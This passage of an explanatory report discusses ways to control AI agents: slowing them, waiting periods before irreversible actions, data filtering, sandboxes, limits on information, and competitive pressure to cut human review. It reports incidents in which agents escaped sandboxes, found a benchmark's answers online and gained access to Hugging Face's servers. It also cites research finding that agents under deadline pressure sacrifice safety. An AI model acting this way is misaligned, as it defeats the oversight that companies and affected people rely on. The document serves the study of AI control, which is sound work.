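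Training seems to help more than this kind of teamwork. In *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026) trained versions of a model with 4 billion weights to play Frogger and Snake, then cut the time per step from 400 tokens to 50. A version trained on games that paused while it thought lost at least 97% of its reward. Another version had trained on games that kept running, first slowly and then faster, and received new information while it was still thinking. It lost 18% on familiar tasks and 31% on a new one. The critic of the StarCraft II experiment was therefore right that an untrained agent's collapse overstates the effect of a slowdown. An agent that has practised under a time limit can keep most of its ability, at least in simple games.

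Some of the most capable models lose the most performance when a task doesn't pause for their responses, because they think for longest. Pan and colleagues tested GPT-6.1-sol and Jev on six types of game, including Mario and Tetris. GPT-6.1-sol did better in five of the six when the games paused for each response. When the games kept running, it averaged 1.51 points out of 100, compared with 13.51 for Jev. In *Reflex First, Reflect Later* (2025), which used a simulated rescue task, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost 0.41 of its score on average when response time was counted, while the much weaker GPT-3.5 lost only 0.12. *ROAR* (2026) found that every model's average score fell when a shooting game ran in real time, although two small models held or slightly improved their scores in some types of match.

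How much speed matters depends on the task. In *Win Fast or Lose Slow*, Kang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared models in the fighting game Street Fighter and in simulated high-frequency share trading. In the fighting game, agents that responded 20% faster consistently beat slower ones. In trading, faster agents got better prices, but small, fast models often misread the market and lost that advantage.

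Pan and colleagues also found that a slow model can help in a fast game by writing instructions for a faster model. Between games, GPT-6.1-sol studied Jev's failures, tried out corrections in paused games and wrote instructions for the next game, which Jev then played alone. After two rounds of this, Jev's average score had risen from 13.51 to 24.19, and it had improved in all six games. Instructions based on the failures alone had not helped, so trying out the corrections seems to have been essential. If a company slows its most capable model but lets faster agents follow that model's instructions, the model's influence on events may therefore slow much less than the company expects.

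None of these experiments measured how well slowing agents protects people. In a game, time pressure comes from cars, falling blocks or a programmed opponent. In most office work, the files stay as they are until the agent gets to them, so a slow agent only finishes later.

### Rate limits and waiting periods

The simplest practical limit on speed is a rate limit. AI companies cap a customer's total tokens per minute, which slows individual copies only if the customer runs few of them or sets a separate cap for each one. A company can also limit how many times per hour an agent uses a particular tool. This seems easier to justify than slowing all the agent's work, because an agent that summarises documents all day rarely needs to send 500 emails in an hour.

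A more selective method is to require a waiting period before actions that nobody can undo. Amazon's cloud business already makes human customers wait at least seven days to delete an encryption key, because deleting it makes all the data it protects unreadable. During that time, anyone with the right permissions can cancel the deletion. The delay causes little inconvenience, since hardly anyone needs to destroy a key immediately.

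How well this works for agents depends on how many actions have to wait. Suppose 10,000 agents each take 190 actions an hour, or 1.9 million in total. If one action in 10,000 is irreversible, 190 an hour need review. A hundred reviewers who spend half an hour on each can handle 200 an hour. If one action in 1,000 is irreversible, 1,900 an hour need review and the reviewers fall far behind.

If actions go ahead by default when the waiting period ends, most will go ahead unreviewed. If they need approval, requests pile up and reviewers come under pressure to approve them unread, much as Lee did when Claude Code asked for permission too often. The definition of an irreversible action therefore has to be narrow enough that the available reviewers can review the actions it covers.

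Waiting can also make a decision out of date. In a game of Snake that Pan and colleagues describe, an agent chose a left turn that was safe when it read the board. The agent took 0.82 seconds to answer, but the snake moved every 0.67 seconds, so it turned too late, hit an obstacle and died. A payment or software update that was sensible on Monday may likewise be a mistake by Thursday. An agent should check the situation again after the wait, and a reviewer should see the result of that check as well as the original reasons.

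Slowing an agent without extending its deadline could also lead it to skip safety checks. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (Jiang and Tang, 2026) lists strict time limits and step budgets among the pressures that can have this effect. One of its scenarios bans flights but gives the agent a deadline that its user can meet only by flying. Jiang and Tang report that agents under such pressure sacrifice safety to finish the task, and that better reasoners more readily find justifications for doing so. Because the scenarios make the rules conflict directly with the goal, they show how agents respond to such a conflict but not how often a slowdown would cause one. Extending deadlines when slowing agents would still be sensible.

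### Trading halts

Financial markets have long had ways to stop automated systems that act faster than people can follow. After the crash of October 1987, US regulators introduced halts for the whole stock market. Under the present rules, trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7%, and again if it falls 13%, except late in the trading day. A fall of 20% closes the market for the rest of the day.

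The best evidence that a short pause can work comes from 6 May 2010, when US share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. As prices fell, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's computers paused trading in an important stock-index future for five seconds. The US market regulators' joint report on the crash found that selling pressure eased during the pause, buyers returned and the price soon began to recover. The pause interrupted a chain of automatic reactions and let new orders arrive. It can hardly have worked by giving people time to analyse the situation, because a person can read only about 25 tokens in five seconds.

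The pause did not apply to individual shares, and more than 20,000 trades in them went through at prices over 60% away from those of moments earlier. A halt for one group of agents could leave a similar gap if other agents that react to the same events keep running. The exchanges limited the damage by later cancelling the share trades, which they could do only because they had records of every trade and the authority to reverse it.

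China's experience was much worse. In January 2016 it introduced a 15-minute trading halt after a fall of 5% and a closure for the day after a fall of 7%. The market hit both limits on the first day. On the fourth day, it hit the second limit within half an hour of opening, a period that included the 15-minute halt, and regulators suspended the system that evening. A common explanation is that the halt encouraged the selling it was meant to calm, because the limits were so close together that traders rushed to sell before the market closed.

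In March 2020, the US trading halt took effect on four days as the pandemic spread. The market never reached the 13% limit, although it closed 12% down on one of those days. Nobody knows how far prices would have fallen without the halts, so this is only weak evidence in their favour. The cases suggest that the design of a halt matters a great deal, and that participants who see a limit coming may change their behaviour before it takes effect. Agents that know about a limit might also hurry to act before they reach it.

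### Whether a slow agent gets there anyway

An obvious objection to slowing agents is that a slow agent goes through the same reasoning steps as a fast one and reaches the same plan, only later. If a plan takes a million tokens to work out, an agent needs about five and a half hours at 50 tokens a second, just over two days at 5, and 23 days at 0.5. The StarCraft II experimenter accepted this and did not claim that running a superintelligent system on slow computers would control it, since it would eventually find a way out. The experimenter hoped only that less intelligent supervisors could keep up with a slow enough system.

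The objection is strongest when the agent's target does not change. A mathematical problem is just as solvable next month, and a patient attacker can still exploit an unrepaired weakness in a company's software. When circumstances change, a slow agent may never be able to carry out its plan, as happened with GPT-3.5 Turbo in StarCraft II. People can cause some of these changes. If a company replaces an agent's login every 24 hours, a plan that depends on the old login can still work after five and a half hours but not after two days.

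Slowing agents down helps mainly if people use the extra time. In July, OpenAI's agents gained access to Hugging Face's servers three days after the test began. Running at a tenth of the speed, they might have taken about a month, if most of those three days went on reasoning rather than waiting for tools. But OpenAI took nine days after the break-in to link it to its own agents. With nobody reading the agents' messages, an extra four weeks might have changed very little.

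OpenAI had missed the significance of its agents' contacts in May, about two months before the attack. A waiting period is more useful if a named person must examine something specific before it ends, and if the agents stay stopped when that person hasn't.

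## What agents know and what they are told

People who slow an agent down gain time to catch a harmful plan. They can also withhold some of the facts the plan would need. How well withholding them works depends on where the agent gets its information, because different people control each source and some sources are harder to close than others.

| Source of information | Who can withhold it | What work suffers |
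|---|---|---|
| Training | The developer, before or during training | Anything that needs the missing subject, for all users |
| Instructions and files for a task | The customer | Finding faults that appear only in real data |
| Tools and web search | The customer, or whoever runs the network | Anything that needs recent facts or software manuals |
| Memory of earlier runs | Whoever stores the notes | Long projects, which have to start again |
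| Other agents | Whoever connects the copies | Large jobs that copies would divide between them |

The information people give an agent with a task is the easiest to manage. A customer can add or remove a file in seconds, and the change affects only one copy. But when a developer leaves a subject out of training, the omission affects every copy of the model, including those working for people with good reasons to ask about it.

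### Leaving a subject out of training

Developers train models on far more text than anyone could read, so they use software to find the documents they don't want. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested such filtering on text related to biological weapons, using fairly harmless facts as a stand-in for dangerous ones. Their stricter filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a technical word list, which was 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.36% in a shorter final stage. The researchers then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens.

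The filtered models showed no loss of general knowledge, but they did no better than chance on a biology test that did not let them compare the possible answers. When the researchers trained them further on 305 million tokens about the missing subject, in up to 10,000 steps, the filtered models resisted relearning it for more than ten times as long as models whose developers had tried to suppress the knowledge after training.

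That is still only about 0.06% of the original amount of training. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one such run costs about $50 in rented chips, and that somebody with suitable text could undo the filter for less than $100. O'Brien and colleagues had argued that the text would be the harder part to get. They used an existing collection of 24,453 documents from a project that had cost over $200,000.

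A filter therefore protects best when the removed material is hard to find. Maiwald and colleagues tested a filter on material that is easy to find. They removed virus proteins, whose sequences are in public databases, from the training data of models that predict how proteins behave. Without the filter, predictions about mutations in virus proteins improved by 0.196 on a correlation scale from the smallest model to the largest, which had 3 billion weights. With the filter, they improved by only 0.071. Predictions for other proteins improved equally with and without the filter. Further training on the removed sequences restored the lost performance for about $80 or less.

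The filter also worked unevenly. Most of the drop in the largest model's performance was on retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, and there was almost no drop on the family that includes influenza. An average score can hide this gap, so developers should test each danger separately.

Removing whole documents from training data also discards a lot of harmless text. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) instead removed individual words and phrases, using medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion weights, did about as well on medical text as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. When they removed whole documents, the filtered model did about as well as an unfiltered one trained with 1/30 of the computing power. Models filtered by word and phrase scored close to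 chance on medical exam questions, and one described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. Scores in other subjects held up, apart from a slight loss in biology.

### How models fill the gaps

Even when a subject is left out of its training data, a model can learn part of it from the rest of the data. The clearest example in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (Marosi and Antal, 2026) is chess. Models trained only on games in which nobody gave check were shown positions with a king in check. They ranked the human player's move first among the legal replies in 65% to 68% of games, compared with 68% to 71% for models trained on ordinary games.

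The gap was larger for the rule that a player must respond to check at all. The researchers trained a related model on games that included checks, but did not train it to predict the replies to them. It gave about half its probability to moves that ignored the check, compared with 2% for a normal model. It had learned what good moves look like from the rest of the game, but had only partly learned the rule about check.

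The same study removed 97% of the documents about the programming language Rust from the training text of a model with 7 billion weights. Only 18% of the model's Rust programs passed the first check for errors, compared with 45% for an unfiltered model. After further training on unfiltered text, in an amount equal to 13% of the original training, the figures were 37% for the filtered model and 41% for the unfiltered one. Marosi and Antal conclude that filtering delays an ability, and that less data is needed to regain it as models improve.

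Filtering training data still works better than removing a skill later. Chess models that had never learned to answer checks needed 5 to 20 times as many tokens to learn the skill as models that had learned it and then lost it. Filtering seems to work less well on habits than on facts. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is because precise scientific knowledge comes from a small number of documents, whereas a tendency to be rude or to go along with harmful requests can come from almost anywhere in the data.

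Researchers disagree about how the effects of filtering change as models grow. Larger models lost more from filtering in both the medical and the protein experiments. But relearning took a smaller share of the original training in larger medical models, and a larger share in larger protein models. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) reversed which of two *Deep Ignorance* models relearned faster by changing how the weights were arranged, without removing any more data or altering the models' answers. Slow relearning may therefore have causes besides missing information, so a developer cannot treat it as proof that the information is gone.

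### Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI used filtering on Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model with about 3 trillion weights, which is about 400 times the size of the largest model in these experiments. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), Moonshot removed cyber-related material from the training text and from the simulated tasks the model practised on, but kept general coding skills.

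Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports results from Moonshot's own test, in which models try to exploit real software flaws. A version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks, the released model solved 81%, and its predecessor, Kimi K3, solved 33.3%. The cuts doubled the share of failed tasks from 9.5% to 19%, but the released model kept about five-sixths of the uncut version's improvement over K3.

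One likely reason is that the cuts came late. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as K3 with much more training on top, so the cuts could hardly remove what K3 had already learned. Another likely reason is that hacking overlaps heavily with ordinary programming. Someone who can find and repair a flaw in a program has most of the skills needed to find and exploit one, and Moonshot wanted the model to be good at programming. Facts about a particular virus are easier to separate from the rest of biology.

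In outside tests, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that the filtered model did about as well as Anthropic's Mythos 5, released in June, on three new simulated networks. Neither model completed the hardest network, but no open-weight model had reached that level before. People who want a model that is better at hacking can also use a different one. Moonshot reports that DeepSeek's open-weight V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on the test of software flaws.

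According to AsiaOne, Moonshot wanted to avoid releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", a narrower aim than making the model harmless. The cuts may have been enough for that, since the best closed models were still ahead. But Moonshot also argues that open-weight models help organisations inspect their own software, including neglected older systems, and a model that is worse at finding flaws is probably worse at this too.

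### When the missing facts arrive in the prompt

A model that never learned a fact can still use it when somebody provides it. O'Brien and colleagues had another model write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from summaries of biology papers. When the prompt included the relevant summary, the filtered and unfiltered models both answered well. Adding a second safeguard, which disrupts a model's handling of the forbidden subject, prevented this. But no model in the study withstood further training combined with supplied facts.

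The questions were designed to be easy enough for a layperson to answer after reading the summary, so the result shows that a filtered model can pick a fact out of a text. It is much weaker evidence that the model could carry out a long project in a field it had never studied, where it would also need to judge which facts matter.

Web search can still fill many of the gaps that a filter leaves in a model's knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person could do the same search, so a model that depends on it may add little to what that person could already do. This is somewhat reassuring about dangerous users, but less so about agents acting on their own, because an agent can search without anyone's help.

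Developers can make use of this weakness when a model's weights are private. A developer could leave sensitive biology out of training, keep it in a separate database and connect the database only for trusted users, such as a vaccine laboratory. The laboratory would keep most of the benefit of the biology data, and the developer could withdraw one customer's access without retraining the model. With an open-weight model, users can connect whatever databases they have.

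### One sandbox for each task

Customers have the most precise control over the instructions and files for a single task, because they can give each copy of an agent its own sandbox. Employees are harder to restrict this tightly, because they need access for many different tasks and remember what they read in earlier ones.

In Understanding AI, Timothy Lee predicts that the sandboxes AI agents work in will rarely have to contain real user data. The customer does not need to approve each step, because the copy of the agent cannot reach anything outside its sandbox. If the result is poor, the customer can try again with a new copy and different instructions.

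Suppose a company's payroll program pays too much for overtime. The rule is that staff get their normal hourly rate for the first 40 hours of the week and one and a half times that rate for the rest. The company gives an agent the program, the rule and 50 invented employees, one of whom earns $20 an hour and worked 46 hours. That employee should get:

40 × $20 + 6 × $30 = $980

The program calculates $1,380, which is 46 × $30. The agent can see that the program applies the higher rate to every hour. It can then correct the mistake and check all 50 employees again. Real salaries would not have helped, because the mistake is in how the program applies the rule.

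The sandbox is less suitable when the problem comes from the real data. One employee's record might show negative hours from a correction years ago, which the program handles wrongly. None of the invented employees has such a record, so the agent finds nothing wrong. Someone with access to the real payroll has to find the odd entry and add an invented version of it to the test data. A company in a hurry may prefer to give the agent the real records.

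An agent may be able to work out salaries from real records even after the salary column is deleted. Suppose staff pay 20% tax on monthly earnings above $1,000, and the agent can see that one person paid $640 in tax. That person earned $640 ÷ 0.2 = $3,200 above the threshold, or $4,200 in total. Averages can also reveal salaries. If a team of five earns $4,000 a month on average, and the average rises to $4,200 when a sixth person joins, the newcomer earns 6 × $4,200 − 5 × $4,000 = $5,200. Invented records avoid this problem, as long as they aren't lightly edited real ones.

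The corrected program eventually has to leave the sandbox and run on everyone's real pay. A careless or hostile agent could have written code that stores the salaries or sends them somewhere. Lee proposes the process that many software companies already use. An experienced developer reads the changes, automatic tests look for errors, and the company tries the new version on a small share of users before everyone gets it. For payroll, the company could also run the program on a machine with no internet connection. With the sandbox, people check what the agent produces instead of watching it work, which usually takes much less time.

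This requires somebody to decide what each task needs. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre advises organisations to settle who approves an agent's access, who monitors it and who can stop it before they connect it to real data. A company that starts thousands of copies a day cannot have a manager choose what goes into each sandbox, so it will need standard packages for common tasks, and these will tend to contain a little more than any one task requires.

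### Search, memory and messages

An agent with web access can find information that nobody chose to give it. Constantin reports that in August 2026 Kimi K3 escaped a test sandbox and found a benchmark's answers online. But cutting off the web completely makes an agent less useful. A coding agent often needs the manual for software that has changed since the model was trained, and in Epoch AI's tests, web search seemed to help even with difficult maths problems.

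A company can store manuals on its own machines or let an agent visit only a short list of websites. This covers routine work fairly well, but someone has to keep the list up to date. It works badly for open-ended research, where the useful page may be on a site nobody thought to include. Search also sends information out. If an agent looks up a rare illness together with a customer's home town, the search company learns something about the customer.

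Memory is easier to withhold because a new copy has no memory of earlier runs unless someone stores notes and lets the copy read them. Without notes, copies repeat earlier work and mistakes. But notes help with unwanted projects as much as with legitimate ones, as they did in Anthropic's experiments on self-replication.

A compromise is to let a person read the notes before the next copy gets them. At 50 tokens a second, one day of an agent's output would take a person more than 200 hours to read, while a 2,000-token summary would take about six minutes. The reviewer sees only what the agent wrote down, but so does the next copy if it has no other access to the earlier run.

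Messages from other agents are the hardest source to restrict without losing the benefit. Keeping agents completely separate would have prevented the contact that led to the attack on Hugging Face, but it also prevents them from dividing a job. A company can instead allow only short reports in a fixed form, for example with the task number, whether the task is finished and where the result is. This would suit 100 agents that each search a different part of a database, but it would work less well for a team of agents writing software, because one agent could not warn another about a problem that the form has no space for.

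### Leakproof systems and oracles

Philosophers considered much stricter limits on information before there were AI agents. In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), David Chalmers discussed a "leakproof" system, which would exist in a simulated world on a computer, with no information passing between that world and ours. A system that knows nothing of humans cannot plan against them or persuade them to release it.

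Chalmers recognised that an AI completely sealed inside a simulated world would be useless to people outside it. Observing it at all lets some information out. If people watched but sent nothing in, they might see it prove theorems about numbers, which hold in any world. It could not help with malaria unless somebody described the parasite, the mosquito and the human body to it. Each description makes the system more useful but also gives it more information about the people outside. The simulated world itself contains clues about them, since they designed it.

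An oracle, a confined system that only answers questions, loses some of this safety in order to be useful. Stuart Armstrong's objection that the questions themselves give away information becomes stronger as the questions get more practical. Asking which of a city's hospitals should get the last 10,000 doses of a vaccine reveals a great deal about the person asking, while a question about prime numbers reveals almost nothing.

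People can also limit the length of an oracle's answers. Twenty yes-or-no answers can distinguish between 2²⁰ possibilities, or about a million. That is enough to pick the most promising compound from researchers' list of a million, and it leaves little room for persuasion. But it is not nearly enough to explain how to make a new compound or to write a program. A longer answer can do both, but it can also mislead readers in ways they may not notice.

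A chatbot without web access is roughly an oracle, and the history of chatbots suggests that people want systems that do more than answer questions. If a chatbot explains how to repair 300 faults in a program, somebody still has to make the repairs. Companies gave models tools so that the models could do that work themselves.

### What an agent can work out for itself

Withholding a fact from an agent does not help much if the agent can deduce it. Information gained by reasoning from what one already knows is sometimes called logical information. For example, a payroll agent gains logical information when it calculates a salary from a tax payment.

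One theoretical proposal would limit this too. Suppose people want a system to find a treatment for cancer without learning how to manipulate the person who approves its plans. An overseeing program would check each calculation the system wants to run and estimate how much the result would help to predict that person's reactions. Let H stand for the person's reactions, K for the results the system already has and X for the new result. The overseer would allow the calculation only if:

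P(H | K and X) is not much more certain than P(H | K)

The system could then think as hard as it liked about tumours while remaining ignorant about the person.

The proposal has several weaknesses. A refusal reveals to the system that the forbidden calculation has something to do with the person. Results that look harmless one at a time may be revealing together, so each check takes the overseer longer as results accumulate. The system might also ask to run another capable program, which could then exploit the overseer's mistakes. And if the overseer can already predict the person perfectly, no result can make its prediction more certain, so it will allow every calculation.

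Many calculations also have more than one use. A faster way to solve large sets of equations would help a system model both tumours and human behaviour. An overseer that forbids the method to limit how well the system predicts people would also make it worse at medicine.

The most serious difficulty is that an agent forbidden to think about people at all can do little for them, because helping people requires knowing about them. A good cancer treatment, for example, is one that patients can tolerate and doctors are willing to use. Finding a plan that people will accept partly involves learning what they accept.

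This argument is convincing against keeping an agent ignorant of people in general, but weaker against smaller restrictions. The payroll agent has to know that employees expect correct pay, but not which manager will review its code or what that manager approved last month. Withholding such details leaves the agent with general knowledge of human behaviour but makes it harder to tailor an argument to one person. Ignorance of people also doesn't guarantee safety, since an agent can delete a hospital's records without understanding anyone who works there.

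It is still uncertain how far today's models can deduce dangerous knowledge from harmless text, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists this among the unsolved questions about filtering. Marosi and Antal compared how models learn facts that fit with other knowledge and facts that do not. They left the names of capital cities in a model's training text but did not train the model to predict them. Later, they taught some versions the real capitals and others a scrambled list that assigned the wrong capital to each country. Late in training, the scrambled list took 12 times as many tokens to learn as the real one, compared with only 1.3 times as many for a model starting from scratch. The rest of the text had evidently prepared the model to learn the true capitals but not arbitrary ones.

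A random password is arbitrary in the same way. If a machine picks 12 characters from the 62 letters and digits, there are 62¹², or about 3 × 10²¹, possible passwords. An agent that made a million guesses a second would need about 100 million years to try them all, and a system that locks after ten wrong guesses would stop it almost immediately. Better reasoning does not improve the odds, because the characters follow no pattern. But an agent may be able to work out a password that a person made from a pet's name and a year of birth.

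Unpublished measurements fall between these cases. Suppose a laboratory has measured the melting point of a new alloy and kept the figure secret. One model might estimate it to within 50 degrees from published data on similar alloys, and a better model to within 10. Secrecy still protects the exact figure, but it gives less protection against a close estimate as models improve. A company that relies on an agent's ignorance is therefore safest with randomly generated secrets, provided they are never stored in a file the agent can read.

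## Whether companies keep limits that cost them money

A company that runs fewer agents than its chips allow, or makes them wait for a person's approval, gives up work it could have sold. Unless a law or contract forbids it, the company can loosen the limit at any time, and a competitor may loosen its own limits first.

### The competition dilemma

*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023; published in *Science* in 2024) argues that as agents become faster and cheaper than people, companies, governments and armed forces may have to "cut back on expensive human verification" of AI decisions or lose to rivals that do. People would then hand important roles to agents without the agents having to scheme for them.

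Competition can push even careful companies to stop checking their AI agents' work. Suppose two firms sell the same service, and checking the agents' work makes up a fifth of each firm's costs. If one firm stops checking, it can cut its prices by nearly a fifth and earn the same profit. The other then has to do the same or lose customers, even if its managers think the checks are worth having.

Timothy Lee's article in Understanding AI replies directly to this passage. Lee points out that many organisations could already be far more productive with less oversight, but they haven't cut it back. Engineers at big banks and health care providers complain about the bureaucracy, but in these industries a serious mistake does more harm than a delay. Managers aren't fired for holding too many meetings, but they face professional and legal trouble if a decision they approved goes badly wrong.

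Lee adds that carrying out a decision usually takes much longer than reviewing it. An agent might draw up a perfect factory blueprint in five minutes, but building the factory would take months or years. A month of review would hardly change the opening date, and it might reveal that the chief executive's instructions had left out an important goal. Lee expects agents to lead some organisations to take slightly more risk, but not to abandon human review.

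### Where dropping review saves time

Lee offers reasons and examples rather than data, and they fit some kinds of work much better than others. A rough way to compare them is to ask how much of the total time goes on review:

total time = agent's work + human review + everything else

The durations below are invented, but they show how different the answers can be.

| Work | Agent's work | Human review | Everything else | Time saved by dropping review |
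|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing a web application | 2 hours | 8 hours | 1 hour of automatic tests | 73% |
| Changing a bank's rules for approving loans | 1 day | 30 days | 90 days of trials | 25% |
| Building a factory | 1 day | 30 days | 600 days of permits and construction | 5% |
| Testing an idea in AI research | 3 hours | 5 hours | 24 hours of computing | 16% |

The dilemma is most serious in software, because review soon takes up most of the time once agents write the code, and mistakes are often easy to reverse. How much harm an error could do still matters. Lee notes that a video game start-up might skip formal code review, while a large hospital system might test an update for months.

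Evidence from finance supports both sides. A bank has little reason to rush out a new lending rule that could lead to fines and bad loans. But a trading firm that had a person approve every order could not compete with automated traders, so people set limits in advance instead. The halts that stop the whole US stock market came from regulators, not from an agreement among firms to slow down.

Lee's best case is building a factory. The argument applies less well to running one, because an agent that adjusts machines every few seconds can't wait a month for review.

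In AI research, the 16% saving would let a company test about 19% more ideas in the same time, and some of those ideas would speed up later research. Competitors are often only months apart. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, expect AI doing AI research to determine the pace of progress within a few years, according to Gizmodo. Lee's reply is weakest here because much of the work happens on computers and people outside the company would bear much of the harm from a serious failure.

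### How much freedom companies give agents

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives the most detailed figures. In May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company added to its main codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. This figure measures only who writes the code, and engineers still direct and review the work.

In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The company warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, but someone still has to review all that code. If an engineer spent a quarter of the working day on review in 2024 and now spends the whole day reviewing eight times as much code, each line gets half as much time.

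Anthropic reports that human code review has become a bottleneck. This suggests that the company has kept human review but has a growing reason to do less of it. An automated Claude reviewer now also reads every proposed change. In a test on past changes, it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on the company's website. However, a model that reviews its own code may miss bugs for the same reasons it wrote them.

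Engineers do not always work much faster when AI writes a large share of their code. One reader of Lee's article cited 2025 figures from Google, where AI wrote 30% of the code but engineers had become only 10% faster. The pressure on code reviewers has probably grown since then. GitHub, the website where most programmers store their code, recorded about a billion saved changes in 2025 and 275 million a week by mid-2026, or about 14 billion a year. Many of these changes may be tiny or never reach a product, but the number of people who can read code has certainly not grown 14-fold.

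Anthropic cites METR's finding that Claude Opus 4.6 could complete tasks that would take a person 12 hours, and Claude Mythos Preview tasks that would take at least 16. The agents succeed only half the time on tasks of that length, and they may finish much sooner than a person would. In one case, Claude took about two hours to trace a fault that had crashed tens of thousands of training jobs, work that would normally have taken a person two or three days. METR's figures therefore show how much work a company could hand over at once, but they are weak evidence of how long it leaves agents alone.

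A better example of actual freedom is an Anthropic safety research project, published in April 2026, on how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Agents proposed and ran all the experiments, using a combined 800 hours and about $18,000 of computing. They closed 97% of the gap between the worst and best possible results, while two human researchers closed 23% in about a week. People had chosen the problem and the scoring method, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-size models. The project shows that Anthropic will let agents work on their own when their results can be scored, but it isn't evidence that the company will do the same with decisions that are hard to score.

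Anthropic's staff also correct agents or take over from them less often than they did a year ago. On the most open-ended tasks, 76% of sessions succeeded in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. But Claude judged the sessions, and counted one as a success if the agent clearly finished the task without needing corrections. The figure would rise if agents made fewer mistakes or if engineers checked their work less carefully.

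At least one company, StrongDM, has dropped human code review. In its Software Factory, described in Ethan Mollick's newsletter One Useful Thing, people decide what to build but no human writes or reviews the code. This shows that a company will give up review voluntarily, but one case is not evidence of how common the practice is or how well it works. Mollick thinks it can make sense for software, because tests can show whether a program works, but he advises most organisations against it. He also suspects that full automation is becoming the default because it is the easy option. One reader went further and argued that managers have no reason to keep people involved if doing so makes automation less efficient.

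Agents still make so many mistakes that many companies have a commercial reason to keep people involved. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that current techniques cannot reduce failures to the level that many high-stakes settings require. Human judgement also still helps in AI research. Anthropic looked at 129 moments when its researchers had taken a wrong turn, and Mythos Preview suggested a better next step in 64% of them. In another 127 cases where the researchers had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. A company that keeps people in charge because models still fall short may stop when they improve, so its present caution is weak evidence of what it will do later.

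### Ten times as many agents at one firm

A simple example shows when loosening a limit pays. Suppose a firm runs 100 agents, and each does work worth $30,000 a year after computing costs. Ten reviewers, who cost $100,000 each, check everything. A serious failure, such as a leak of all customer records, would cost the firm $100 million. With full review, each agent has a 1 in 20,000 chance of causing one in a given year, so the expected cost is:

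100 × 1/20,000 × $100 million = $500,000 a year

The firm could now run ten times as many agents. It could also hire ten times as many reviewers, or keep the ten it has and accept a higher risk from each agent.

| | Value of work | Cost of reviewers | Expected cost of failure | Net gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 agents, 10 reviewers | $3 million | $1 million | $0.5 million | $1.5 million |
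| 1,000 agents, 100 reviewers | $30 million | $10 million | $5 million | $15 million |
| 1,000 agents, 10 reviewers, twice the risk per agent | $30 million | $1 million | $10 million | $19 million |
| 1,000 agents, 10 reviewers, four times the risk per agent | $30 million | $1 million | $20 million | $9 million |

Keeping only ten reviewers saves $9 million a year, so it pays until the expected annual cost of failure rises by the same amount, from $5 million to $14 million. That happens when each agent becomes 2.8 times as risky. The firm can see the saving in its accounts but can only guess at the risk. If the risk doubles, the firm should expect one serious failure every ten years, and it has a 61% chance of avoiding one for five years. Managers who cut back on review would probably look right for quite a while, and competitors would be tempted to copy them.

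The firm also counts only its own losses. If each failure caused another $150 million of harm to customers and others, the total gain would be $7.5 million with 100 reviewers and $4 million with ten reviewers and twice the risk. The firm would still prefer ten reviewers unless it had to pay for that harm.

Lee's view is more plausible if the extra agents are less useful. If each of the additional 900 did work worth only $10,000, the firm would lose $3 million a year with full review and make $1 million with ten reviewers and twice the risk. It would do best to stay at 100 agents and make $1.5 million. So a company may keep a limit on copies simply because it has run out of valuable work for them, but AI companies have plenty of research ideas to test.

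### Proposals for a shared limit

If competition makes limits hard to keep, companies could all agree to keep them. On 30 November 2026, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable, but a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit.

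Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the first limit in OpenAI's proposal would depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do. The proposal doesn't specify where to set that limit, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. It relies on companies' consent, unlike the bills and treaties that would bind them by law.

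OpenAI and Anthropic have both accepted some delay without such an agreement. Constantin reports that OpenAI temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models in September after an agent got out of a sandbox, which the company says came "at a real competitive cost". *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in late November Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for its next model by six weeks because of concerns about AI improving itself. These cases count against the strongest version of the dilemma, in which no company can afford to slow down. But a pause of a few weeks costs much less than a lasting limit. Anthropic expects it would slow down or pause if the other leading developers verifiably did the same, and thinks a pause by one company would mostly change who is in the lead.

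### Perplexity as a yardstick

A shared limit needs a shared measure. Pachocki had suggested one a week earlier, on 22 November. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Before each token, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. If it gave the tokens that actually came next the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, then:

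perplexity = (1/p₁ × 1/p₂ × … × 1/pₙ)^(1/n)

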